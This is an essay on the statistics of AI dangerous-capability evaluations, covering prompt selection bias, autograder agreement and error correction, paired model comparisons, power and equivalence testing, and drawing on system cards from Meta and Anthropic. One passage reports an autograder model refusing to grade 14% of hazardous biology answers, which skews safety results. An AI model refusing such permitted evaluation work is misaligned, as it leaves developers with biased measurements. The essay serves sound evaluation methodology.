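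Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the ranking. Such defects therefore matter more when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold than when it compares two models. They can also make a model look incapable of something it can do. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable after the fixes.

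Seah and colleagues found similar problems in Intercode. One prompt contained an instruction to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was really named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of a virtual machine fault appeared in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, though a more capable model could probably have worked around many of these faults.

### Averaging over prompts

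One way to deal with an arbitrary choice is to vary it. Suppose a tester writes $J$ reasonable prompts and makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ items with every prompt. If $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between the prompts' true average scores, the variance of the overall score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{J} + \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\omega^2}{nJK},$$

where $\tau^2$ and $\omega^2$ are the between-item and within-item variances, as before. A further term, for prompts that suit some items better than others, also shrinks as $J$ grows.

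The table compares two ways to use 400 attempts in the earlier 40-item example, assuming the prompts' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Design | Standard error, these 40 items | Standard error, similar items in general |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, ten attempts per item | 3.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Ten prompts, one attempt per item with each | 1.5 | 6.3 |

Using ten prompts gives a better estimate of the average without requiring more attempts, and it lets the tester measure $\sigma_P$. A tester with a single prompt would calculate standard errors of only 1.2 and 6.2 points, which leave out the variation between prompts.

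The same approach works for scaffolds, but three scaffolds are too few to estimate a variance well. The average is useful only if somebody might sensibly use each of the prompts. Adding five bad prompts would lower the score and make the model look safer.

### Reporting the best prompt

Attackers can try several prompts and keep the one that works best, so the average score across prompts may understate what they could do. For this reason, Meta tested a range of system prompts and reported the highest performance it observed in each area. It seems to have picked one prompt for all of CWM's text-only biology tests, since the published pathogen score of 31.2% is below the 34.0% that one of the six prompts achieved.

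The best of several prompts' scores is biased upward, because run-to-run noise has usually raised the highest score. Suppose six prompts are equally good and a tester runs each once on the 40-item test, where this noise has a standard error of 3.9 points. The highest of the six scores will on average be 1.27 standard errors, or about 5 points, too high. Ten attempts per item would reduce this bias to about 1.6 points.

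Repeating the test more times can't remove all of the bias, though. A prompt may happen to suit these 40 items but do no better than the others on new ones. If the tester chooses it for that reason, the score will overstate the model's accuracy on new items.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows how much selection can raise scores. The researchers replaced the correct answer to each science question with the paraphrase the model rated highest, and left the wrong answers alone. Accuracy rose by about 8% to 14% in three small models. The researchers concluded that the models often knew the answer but were misled by the wording. That may be partly true, but giving only the correct answer several chances to be rated highest would raise accuracy even if no wording was clearer than another.

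Held-out items correct the bias. The tester divides the items into two halves, picks the best prompt on the first half and reports its score on the second. With a small test it is better to use both halves:

1. Choose the best prompt on half A and record its score on half B.
2. Choose the best prompt on half B and record its score on half A.
3. Average the two scores.

Every item then counts towards the result, but no item is used to choose the prompt it is scored with. If different prompts score best on the two halves, the average describes the method of choosing a prompt more than any one prompt. With only 20 items in each half, the tester will also sometimes choose a weaker prompt.

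Developers can choose prompts on a similar public test so that they don't have to split a scarce private one. Seah and colleagues recommend trying settings on a handful of representative tasks before the full test. Developers should then leave those tasks out of the final score.

The upward bias is less worrying when a developer wants to show that a model is safe, because it makes the model look more dangerous. When two models are compared, the bias can mislead in either direction. If a company tries twenty prompts on an old model and two on a new one, the new model may look safer only because the company put less effort into finding the best prompt for it.

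### Are error bars false precision?

Some people would say all this makes confidence intervals misleading. If a poor scaffold can lower a model's score by 30 points, an interval of plus or minus 7 points makes the model's ability seem better known than it is.

A score's confidence interval covers only the setup the tester used. Segato similarly notes that hardware effects come on top of the usual interval. But sampling error can be the larger problem. The 95% interval for CWM's Cybench score runs from 14% to 40%, far wider than most of the scaffold effects Liu and Han measured.

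Testers also need error bars to tell whether a change in elicitation helped. If a tester adds a tool and the score rises from 10 challenges to 13, the gain could be chance. Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task test with one run per scaffold would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, one run per scaffold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. A team that ignores sampling error may keep changes that did nothing and drop ones that worked.

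Under-elicitation lowers the score, so it should not simply be added to the variance as if it could push the score either way. If experiments on similar models showed that better tools add 10 points, for example, a cautious tester would raise the top of CWM's interval from 40% to 50% and leave the bottom unchanged. The 10-point estimate would itself be uncertain, and it might not apply to CWM, because models respond very differently to the same scaffold.

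Some kinds of elicitation have not been measured, so there is no data on which to base an allowance. Meta did not test what CWM could do after malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining it to remove its safeguards or add harmful skills. It assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it planned to study fine-tuning in future evaluations. Anyone can download CWM's weights, so an attacker with the right skills could try it. Repeating Meta's existing tests on the original model would not show what a maliciously fine-tuned version could do.

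## When graders disagree

Testers also choose the grader before the first run. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice answer or check whether a hacking agent found the right flag. But a person or an AI model has to judge a plan for growing a dangerous virus, because good plans can differ in many ways and nobody can responsibly test one by following it.

### How people and models grade

Experts usually grade against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests AI models on flawed laboratory protocols, describes a careful version of this. Two biology experts independently scored each sampled answer without knowing which model wrote it or how the autograder had scored it. A repair to a protocol earned 0, 1 or 2 points.

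Hiding the autograder's score matters because seeing it can influence the expert. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) warns that displaying the AI model's verdict on the labelling form pulled the human labels towards that verdict.

An autograder marks an answer using the question and a rubric or reference solution. It can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few, but it may refuse to grade hazardous ones. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) used Claude Mythos 5.1 as a second grader for 450 attempts at designing DNA constructs. Claude declined to grade 63 of them (14%) under its own safety policy, and the researchers left those out of the comparison. If a developer's only autograder refused to grade the most dangerous-looking answers and the developer dropped them, the tested model could look safer than it is.

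Rubrics can also be lenient. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), agents earned some rubric credit on 94% of 770 attempts, but few passed a strict check of the final result.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

To check a grader, testers usually have a second one mark the same answers. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
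| Grader A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 85 |

The two graders agree on 90% of the answers, only 8 percentage points more than they would by chance. Each grader fails 90 of the 100 answers. If they assigned their passes and fails at random, both would fail an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would pass it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for 82% agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, $p_o$, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

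$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Here the graders agree easily on the many bad answers, but when one passes an answer, the other passes it only half the time. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer most needs those few passes to be graded correctly.

However, kappa depends heavily on the pass rate. If the graders had both passed 45 answers, both failed 45 and disagreed on 10, with each grader passing five of those, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an extreme case from chemistry grading. About 93% of answers met one criterion, so an autograder could be 93% accurate by passing every answer. Kappa for that criterion was close to zero.

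The next table adds figures from *BIABench* (2026), in which an expert and an autograder marked how well agents analysed microscope images. The cloning figures compare Mythos 5.1 with the benchmark's own grading.

| What the graders marked | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning tasks with experimental records | 99.3% | 0.98 |
| Cloning tasks that required a new construction | 84.4% | 0.65 |
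| Image analysis, all items | 87% | 0.67 |
| Image analysis, critical items only | 97% | 0.52 |

The critical items row has higher agreement but a lower kappa than the other image-analysis row. The expert marked only 8 of the 221 critical items as failures, and the autograder caught four of those. With so few failures, the kappa is very uncertain.

### Grader noise and grader bias

Two graders can disagree because of noise, meaning that either might mark the same answer differently on another day. They can also disagree because of bias, a consistent tendency to be strict, be lenient or reward the wrong things. Noise is random error and bias is systematic, so averaging more marks reduces only the noise.

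Suppose an autograder wrongly passes 5% of bad answers. If its errors are independent from one grading to the next, taking a majority vote of three gradings reduces the rate to 0.7%. But if it errs because certain bad answers look convincing, it will pass the same answers all three times, and the rate will stay at 5%.

*BIABench* may contain an example of such a bias. On questions about whether the agent had chosen its tools well, the autograder passed half of the items the expert failed. It tended to give credit for the agent's account of its work. An autograder might pass a fluent but wrong virology protocol for the same reason.

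Using different AI models as graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts and three AI models rated fictional patient descriptions. The AI models agreed closely with one another in every condition, with a median above 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But on one measure, agreement among all five graders fell to 0.10, mainly because the AI models differed from the experts. Reflection's three-model vote on biology answers would have missed a bias that all three models shared.

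### From grading errors to a pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Together they determine the pass rate a tester will observe:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true rate}) \times (1-\text{specificity}).$$

If a model answers 2% of questions correctly and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, then out of 1,000 answers, 20 are correct and the grader passes 18 of them. It also passes 49 of the 980 wrong ones. The observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the answers the grader passes are wrong.

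This grader overstates true rates below a third and understates those above it. A grader can therefore seem accurate on one model and be far off on another. In *BIABench*, the autograder wrongly passed 27% of the items that the expert failed and wrongly failed 7% of those the expert passed. Because the expert passed 73% of the items, these errors almost cancelled, and the autograder passed 75%. If the same error rates held for a model that succeeds 2% of the time, the autograder would give it a score of 28%.

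Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 2%. But a tester has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from answers that experts have also marked, which adds uncertainty. If the experts found $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected rate $\hat\theta$ is approximately

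$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate on $n$ test answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity.

Suppose a model's true score is 2%, but the grader passes 7 of 100 answers. To measure the grader's accuracy, experts have marked 100 answers as correct and 100 as wrong. Correcting the score for the grader's errors raises the standard error from 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points. The Wilson interval for the uncorrected score runs from 3% to 14%, which excludes the true score. The corrected interval, with small-sample adjustments by Lee and colleagues, runs from 0% to 11%, and would be wider if it weren't cut off at zero.

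Almost all of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity, so experts should spend most of their time grading wrong answers. If they grade too few, the correction can produce impossible rates. In the study of AI recommendations, one catalogue had only three negative labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

When successes are rare, it may be better to estimate the success rate from the experts' marks alone. If experts marked 200 random answers from the 2% model, the standard error would be 1.0 point. If they instead marked 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to calibrate the autograder, the standard error would be 2.5 points, even if the autograder then marked an unlimited number. Experts could also check every answer the autograder passes. Out of 1,000 answers, they would check 67 and find 18 of the 20 correct ones. They would also need to check a sample of the fails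 to estimate how many correct answers the autograder had failed.

The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly on ordinary biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the autograder, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

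| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its interval wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma. Separate corrections avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful. A method that starts from the experts' marks and uses the autograder only to refine them got the direction right, though it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points.

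### A statistical model of the graders

Kappa doesn't show whether graders disagree because of noise or bias. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian model that can help separate the two. The researchers work at AISI and added the method to its HiBayES software.

In a simple version, a person and an autograder both score answers from models A and B on a scale of 1 to 10. The analysis assumes that each score reflects a position $\phi$ on a hidden continuous scale:

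$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 M.$$

$G$ is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the person, and $M$ is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. So $2\beta_1$ is the average difference between the graders and $2\beta_2$ is the average difference between the models. The analysis also estimates the cutpoints between adjacent scores, so going from 3 to 4 doesn't have to be the same improvement as going from 8 to 9.

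Dubois and colleagues apply the approach to a series of simulated examples:

- An autograder gives lower scores than a human expert, but the analysis can still tell that model A is better than model B.
- Two autograders each seem to favour the model they are based on. The estimates overlap enough that the researchers would want more data.
- Three people give higher scores on average than three autograders, and the analysis also estimates how strict each individual grader is.
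- An autograder that compares pairs of answers tends to prefer the longer one.

In another example, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for any number of graders, was below zero, so the graders agreed less than chance would predict. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers adjusted the predictions for each grader's average strictness. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better, but the human graders had given higher scores than the others.

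Because the data were simulated, the examples show what the method can detect but not how biased real autograders are. The method also can't determine which grader is right. If the autograder is stricter than the expert, the autograder may be too strict or the expert too lenient.

### How much can one expert validate?

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on investigating hacked computers and planning the clean-up. This is defensive work, but the reports are open-ended and need the same kind of grading. Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each worth up to 3 points for detecting a problem and up to 2 for planning a fix, where applicable.

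Three autograders, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored the reports independently. Each pair gave exactly the same score 72% to 75% of the time, and their rankings correlated at 0.86 to 0.87. GPT-5.4 Pro was the strictest. None noticeably favoured models from its own developer. Wang and colleagues used the average of the three scores.

One security expert then scored ten attempts at each of 60 randomly chosen checkpoints, covering all ten cases, without seeing the autograders' scores. The expert's and autograders' scores had a correlation of 0.96, an average difference of 0.15 points, and a weighted kappa of 0.94. They differed by no more than one point on 98% of checkpoints.

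These are good results, though the measures are forgiving. The weighted kappa penalises a one-point disagreement only a ninth as much as a three-point one, so 0.94 isn't comparable with the kappas in the earlier table. A one-point difference also covers half of the planning scale. And the 600 attempts came from only ten cases, so they aren't independent.

The validation shows that the autograders apply this rubric much as one expert does, but not whether a second expert would agree with the first. That may matter less here than in biology, because the experts who wrote the checkpoints had already made many of the judgements by specifying what evidence the agent had to find.

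The autograders were slightly stricter than the expert, which Wang and colleagues consider a safeguard against overstating results. In a dangerous-capability test, the same strictness would make a model look safer than it is.

Experts can disagree a lot when a task leaves more to their judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered multiple-choice questions about papers on microbes that may cause cancer, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.34. The researchers caution that, with three experts per question, one different answer could change this figure a lot. Grading research plans is also difficult for AI models. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three leading models had kappas of 0.37 to 0.42 when judging whether plans met the items in a rubric.

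A developer with several expert graders can check whether an autograder disagrees with them more than they disagree with one another. If it doesn't, it is arguably as good a grader as any one of them. The cancer study made this comparison by adding an AI model's answers to the experts' and checking whether agreement fell. A developer with only one expert can't do this, which is one reason *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these tests, calls for developers to report how many people did the grading.

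### When a developer replaces the autograder

Developers often switch to newer autograders, which can create a false trend or hide a real one. Suppose a model's true success rate rises from 2% to 5% between generations. The old model was graded by an autograder with 95% specificity and the new model by one with 99%, and both autograders have 90% sensitivity. The published score would fall from 6.7% to 5.5% even though the true success rate more than doubled.

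Newer autograders aren't always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of five AI models score the same 48 machine-learning research proposals.

| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | 0.30 stricter |
| Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient |
| DeepSeek flash to DeepSeek pro | 0.42 more lenient |
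| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient |

The average can hide worse problems. On a larger set of 300 proposals, the new Mistral model gave 93% of them the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each. The new Gemma model was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert old scores into new ones. Zhang and Yang propose first testing a new autograder on a small fixed set, which takes about 200 gradings. If the new autograder can't distinguish good answers from bad, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks answers differently from the old autograder, the developer should regrade the old answers. If only the average has moved, an adjustment may be enough.

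Even then, an adjustment can leave many errors. On the larger set, the two GPT versions put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of a cutoff. Adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%.

Regrading the old model's saved answers with the new autograder is usually safer. In the hypothetical example, those answers would score 2.8%, so the trend becomes a rise from 2.8% to 5.5%. Regrading is possible only if the developer kept the full answers and not just the scores. If experts marked some of the old answers, the developer can also use those marks to measure the new autograder's sensitivity and specificity without paying for new ones.

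An AI company may also change a model without the tester knowing. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) suggests regularly regrading a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. The answers and the human marks never change, so a lasting shift in the autograder's scores must come from the autograder. In simulated monitoring of chatbot answers, the method detected a switch from one Gemini version to another in all 60 runs.

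Regrading puts both generations on the same scale, but the new autograder may still be less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's, as in Fiedler's biology example. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that graders trained on strong models' answers were somewhat less accurate on weaker models' answers, though about as accurate there as graders trained on the weaker answers. Experts therefore need to mark a sample of answers from both generations.

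## Telling a change between model generations from noise

A new model can outscore an old one by luck, even if the testers use the same items, setup and grader for both. Each score has its own error, so a developer that reports a change needs to know how large a difference luck alone could produce.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

People often draw a 95% interval around each score and check whether the two overlap. Suppose an old model solves 12 of 40 challenges and a new one solves 22 of another 40. The normal intervals run from 16% to 44% and from 40% to 70%, so they overlap. But the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of

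$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2},$$

which is 10.7 points here. The difference of 25 points therefore has an interval of 4 to 46 points, which excludes zero. If the models were equally able, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. That probability is the p-value, and testers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

Requiring the two models' 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict, because it allows for both scores being off by their full margins of error, in opposite directions, at the same time. If the two standard errors are equal, this test gives a false alarm only 0.6% of the time instead of 5%, so it misses many real changes. Some readers instead check whether the new score falls outside the old model's interval. This is too lenient because it ignores the error in the new score, and it raises the false-alarm rate to 17%.

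### Comparing item by item

Developers usually run both generations on the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. The tester subtracts the old model's score from the new model's score on each item and averages the differences. That average, $\bar d$, equals the difference between the two test scores, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2c\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n},$$

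where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two models' item scores and $c$ is the correlation between those scores. The correlation is positive when the items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the test happens to include many hard items, both scores fall, and most of the effect disappears in the subtraction. Luck in the individual attempts doesn't cancel, because each model has its own.

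To compute the standard error of the difference between two models' mean scores, a tester can divide the standard deviation of the $n$ per-item differences by $\sqrt{n}$. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because pairing needs no extra runs. When the two models' scores have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to the correlation between their item scores. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.

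A paired analysis could change the interpretation of one of Meta's results. On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, Meta reported 63.6% plus or minus 2.2 points for CWM and 61.4% plus or minus 2.1 for gpt-oss-120b, and described the two as comparable. If the scores are treated as independent, they differ by 1.4 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' question scores, the gap would be 2.0 standard errors, which is just significant. CWM would still score lower than the other two models in Meta's comparison.

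### Gains, losses and the exact McNemar test

If each model has a single pass or fail on each item, only the items where the results differ tell the tester which model is better. An item is a gain if the new model passes it and the old one failed, and a loss if the reverse happens. If the models are equally able, each changed item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. For $g$ gains and $l$ losses, with more gains than losses,

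$$p = 2\sum_{j=g}^{g+l}\binom{g+l}{j}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{g+l}.$$

Suppose the old model solved 10 of 40 challenges and the new one solved 16. Several combinations of newly solved and newly failed challenges would produce that rise of six.

| Gained | Lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Every row has the same two scores, 10 and 16, but the difference between them is significant only in the first row. An unpaired comparison gives a p-value of about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a rise. Pairing the results could make the rise significant or remove even that weak evidence.

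In the earlier 40-item example, two runs of the same model would disagree on about five items. If the new model fails an item that the old model passed, that is therefore poor evidence that it has become worse at that item.

At least six items have to change for the significance test to reach the 5% level, because five gains and no losses give a p-value of 0.06. Six templates would be half of Meta's native code exploitation test. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. If each task counts as a single win or loss, even a model that beat its predecessor on all five would fall just short of significance.

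A developer that cares only about increases can use a one-sided test, which halves these p-values. Seven gains and one loss would then be significant, with p = 0.035. The developer has to choose the one-sided test before seeing the results, or the real false-alarm rate will be higher than 5%.

System cards seldom publish how many test items only the newer model got right and how many only the older one did. Without those counts, or the correlation between the two models' item scores, outsiders can make only an unpaired comparison.

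### The smallest detectable change

Before running a test, a developer can calculate how large a change it is likely to detect. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, luck would push the observed one below the line half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

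$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE} = 2.8\,\text{SE}.$$

For unpaired single runs on 40 challenges, starting from a true solve rate of 25%, the smallest rise that the test has a good chance of showing as significant, $\delta$, is about 30 points. The new model would have to solve about 22 challenges instead of 10.

Pairing, repeats and new items all reduce this figure. If both models have between-item variance $\tau^2$ and within-item variance $\omega^2$, their true success rates on the items have correlation $r$, and each makes $K$ attempts per item, the paired standard error is

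$$\sqrt{\frac{2\left[(1-r)\tau^2 + \omega^2/K\right]}{n}}.$$

Setting $r$ to zero gives the unpaired version. The table uses the variances from the earlier 40-item example, 0.15 and 0.06, and assumes a correlation of 0.8.

| Design | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, one attempt each | 29 points | 19 points |
| 40 items, ten attempts each | 25 | 12 |
| 160 items, one attempt each | 14 | 9 |
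| 160 items, ten attempts each | 12 | 6 |

Repeated attempts at each item help much more in a paired comparison, where both models are tested on the same items. Without pairing, most of the error comes from the choice of items, which repeats can't reduce. Pairing removes much of that error, so most of what remains is random variation between attempts, and averaging over repeats reduces it.

How much pairing helps depends on how similar the two models are. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired figures for 40 items would be 23 and 18 points. The correlation could be 0.5 if the developer trained the new model heavily on one kind of hacking, so that it gained a lot on some items and nothing on others.

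These figures are for generalized accuracy. For measuring improvement on these 40 items alone, the variance between items does not count, and the smallest detectable change is about 15 points with one attempt per item and 5 with ten. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out.

A large test makes big differences between models clear, but small ones can still be hard to tell from noise. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview once on each of 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known software vulnerabilities. It scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 16-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is about ten standard errors. The 2-point gap between the older models is about 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from noise in an unpaired comparison.

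A single cyber range with ten attempts per model can reliably detect only a very large change. If the old model's true success rate is 30%, the new model's would have to be about 83% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A table by the trade publication R&D World nevertheless describes Mythos Preview as "slightly ahead" of GPT-5.5 on the cyber range The Last Ones, with three solves in ten against two. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview had six solves and GPT-5.5 had three, a result R&D World describes with the words "reopens gap". Neither difference is close to statistically significant, so equally able models could easily have produced both results.

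### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

A test that would probably miss a 20-point rise can't show that there was no rise. CWM solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. CWM scored 2.5 points lower, and the unpaired 95% interval for the difference (CWM minus gpt-oss-120b) is about −22 to +17 points. The result is compatible with CWM being 17 points better at such challenges, although Meta used it to support the claim that CWM was comparable to models already in circulation.

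The paired interval could be much narrower if the two models solved mostly the same challenges. In Meta's results by difficulty, CWM solved seven easy challenges, two medium ones and one hard one, while gpt-oss-120b solved nine, two and none. Their results therefore differ on between 3 and 17 challenges. With 3, the interval would be roughly −11 to +6 points, and with 17, roughly −23 to +18. Meta has the item-level results and could calculate the actual interval.

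A developer that wants to show two models are about equally dangerous needs an equivalence test. It works like this:

1. Before the test, the developer chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter for the decision.
2. It computes a 90% interval for the difference between the models.
3. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the developer can claim equivalence. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, or shows a difference.

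The procedure uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One tests whether the new model is better than the old one by more than the margin, and the other tests whether it is worse by more than that. If only an increase would be worrying, the developer can ignore the lower end of the interval.

The unpaired 90% interval for CWM's score minus gpt-oss-120b's runs from −19 to +14 points, so Meta could not claim that the two are equivalent within a 10-point margin. Instead of calling the models "comparable", Meta could make the weaker claim that CWM is at most 14 points better, which the data support.

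Showing that two models are equivalent takes a lot of data. Suppose two models are equally capable, with the same variances and 0.8 correlation as in the table. A developer would need about 360 items to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 10 points in an unpaired comparison with one attempt per item. Pairing would cut that to about 154 items, and pairing with ten attempts per item would cut it to about 62.

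The equivalence margin is a judgement about risk, so it can't be derived from statistics. A developer who chose the margin after seeing the scores could make it wide enough for almost any pair of models to count as equivalent.

### Did Opus 5.5 differ "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model "differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1" on chemical and biological tests. The card's executive summary gives no margin or interval for this difference. The wording reasonably describes similar scores, but a claim of equivalence also depends on how large a difference the tests could have missed.

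Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 on the version of the Virology Capabilities Test that includes images. If that version has about the 279 questions that Reflection counted, and pairing reduces noise as much as in the table, one run per model would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points.

The other tests are less sensitive. In one, the model has to design DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, so a successor would have to meet them for at least seven before the rise was significant on an exact test. In another, the model has to design RNA sequences, and Anthropic sampled eight attempts per model. With that few attempts, a difference between two models has to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation of a single attempt to have an 80% chance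 of being detected.

Expert ratings can't settle whether the newer model is more capable either. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Several biology experts had evaluated both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a better design because each expert's strictness cancels out in the comparison. They rated the newer model equal to or lower than the older one.

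On this evidence, Anthropic could say that it saw no large jump, but not that it had ruled out a moderate one. Its decision on Opus 5.5 also depended on its finding that the model still had several of the weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it had considered disqualifying for novel weapons work. Anthropic kept the same expanded biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a small undetected rise in capability would matter less than if it had removed them.

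### Many tests at once

A developer that compares two equally able models on 20 independent tests, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks. If two models had the same true performance on every benchmark, about 11 of the 212 comparisons would still, on average, be significant at the 5% level by chance.

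The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.0025. On a 40-item test, that requires at least ten gains with no losses. The smallest detectable change also grows by more than a third. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and flags it and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flags will be false alarms.

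Both corrections make it easier to miss a real rise, which is often the more serious mistake in safety testing. A developer shouldn't use Bonferroni to dismiss a worrying result on a pathogen test because it also ran 19 other tests. It can name the few tests that matter most in advance and treat unexpected rises elsewhere as reasons to collect more data, preferably with new items. Rerunning only the tests that showed a rise and reporting only the new scores would discard evidence from the first round.

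Equivalence on every test becomes harder to show as the number of tests grows. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model is equivalent to its predecessor on all five of its biology tests. If the models really are equal and each independent test has an 80% chance of establishing this, the developer will succeed on all five only about a third of the time.

Several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in its card. If two models were equally able and there were no ties, the newer one would lead on all of six independent tests, for example, only 1.6% of the time. Hacking tests overlap in the skills they need, so six wins are weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent.

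### Scores near the ceiling

If the old model solves 38 of 40 items, the new one can gain at most two, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5 however much better the new model is. Two scores near 100% are therefore weak evidence that the models are equivalent. The same is true of scores near zero, such as those of the four models that failed on all ten Hack The Box machines.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic stopped reporting tests of AI research ability scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer separated recent model generations. It kept tests with no maximum score, such as speeding up a program that trains a language model. The average speed-up on that test rose from 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5 to 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview.

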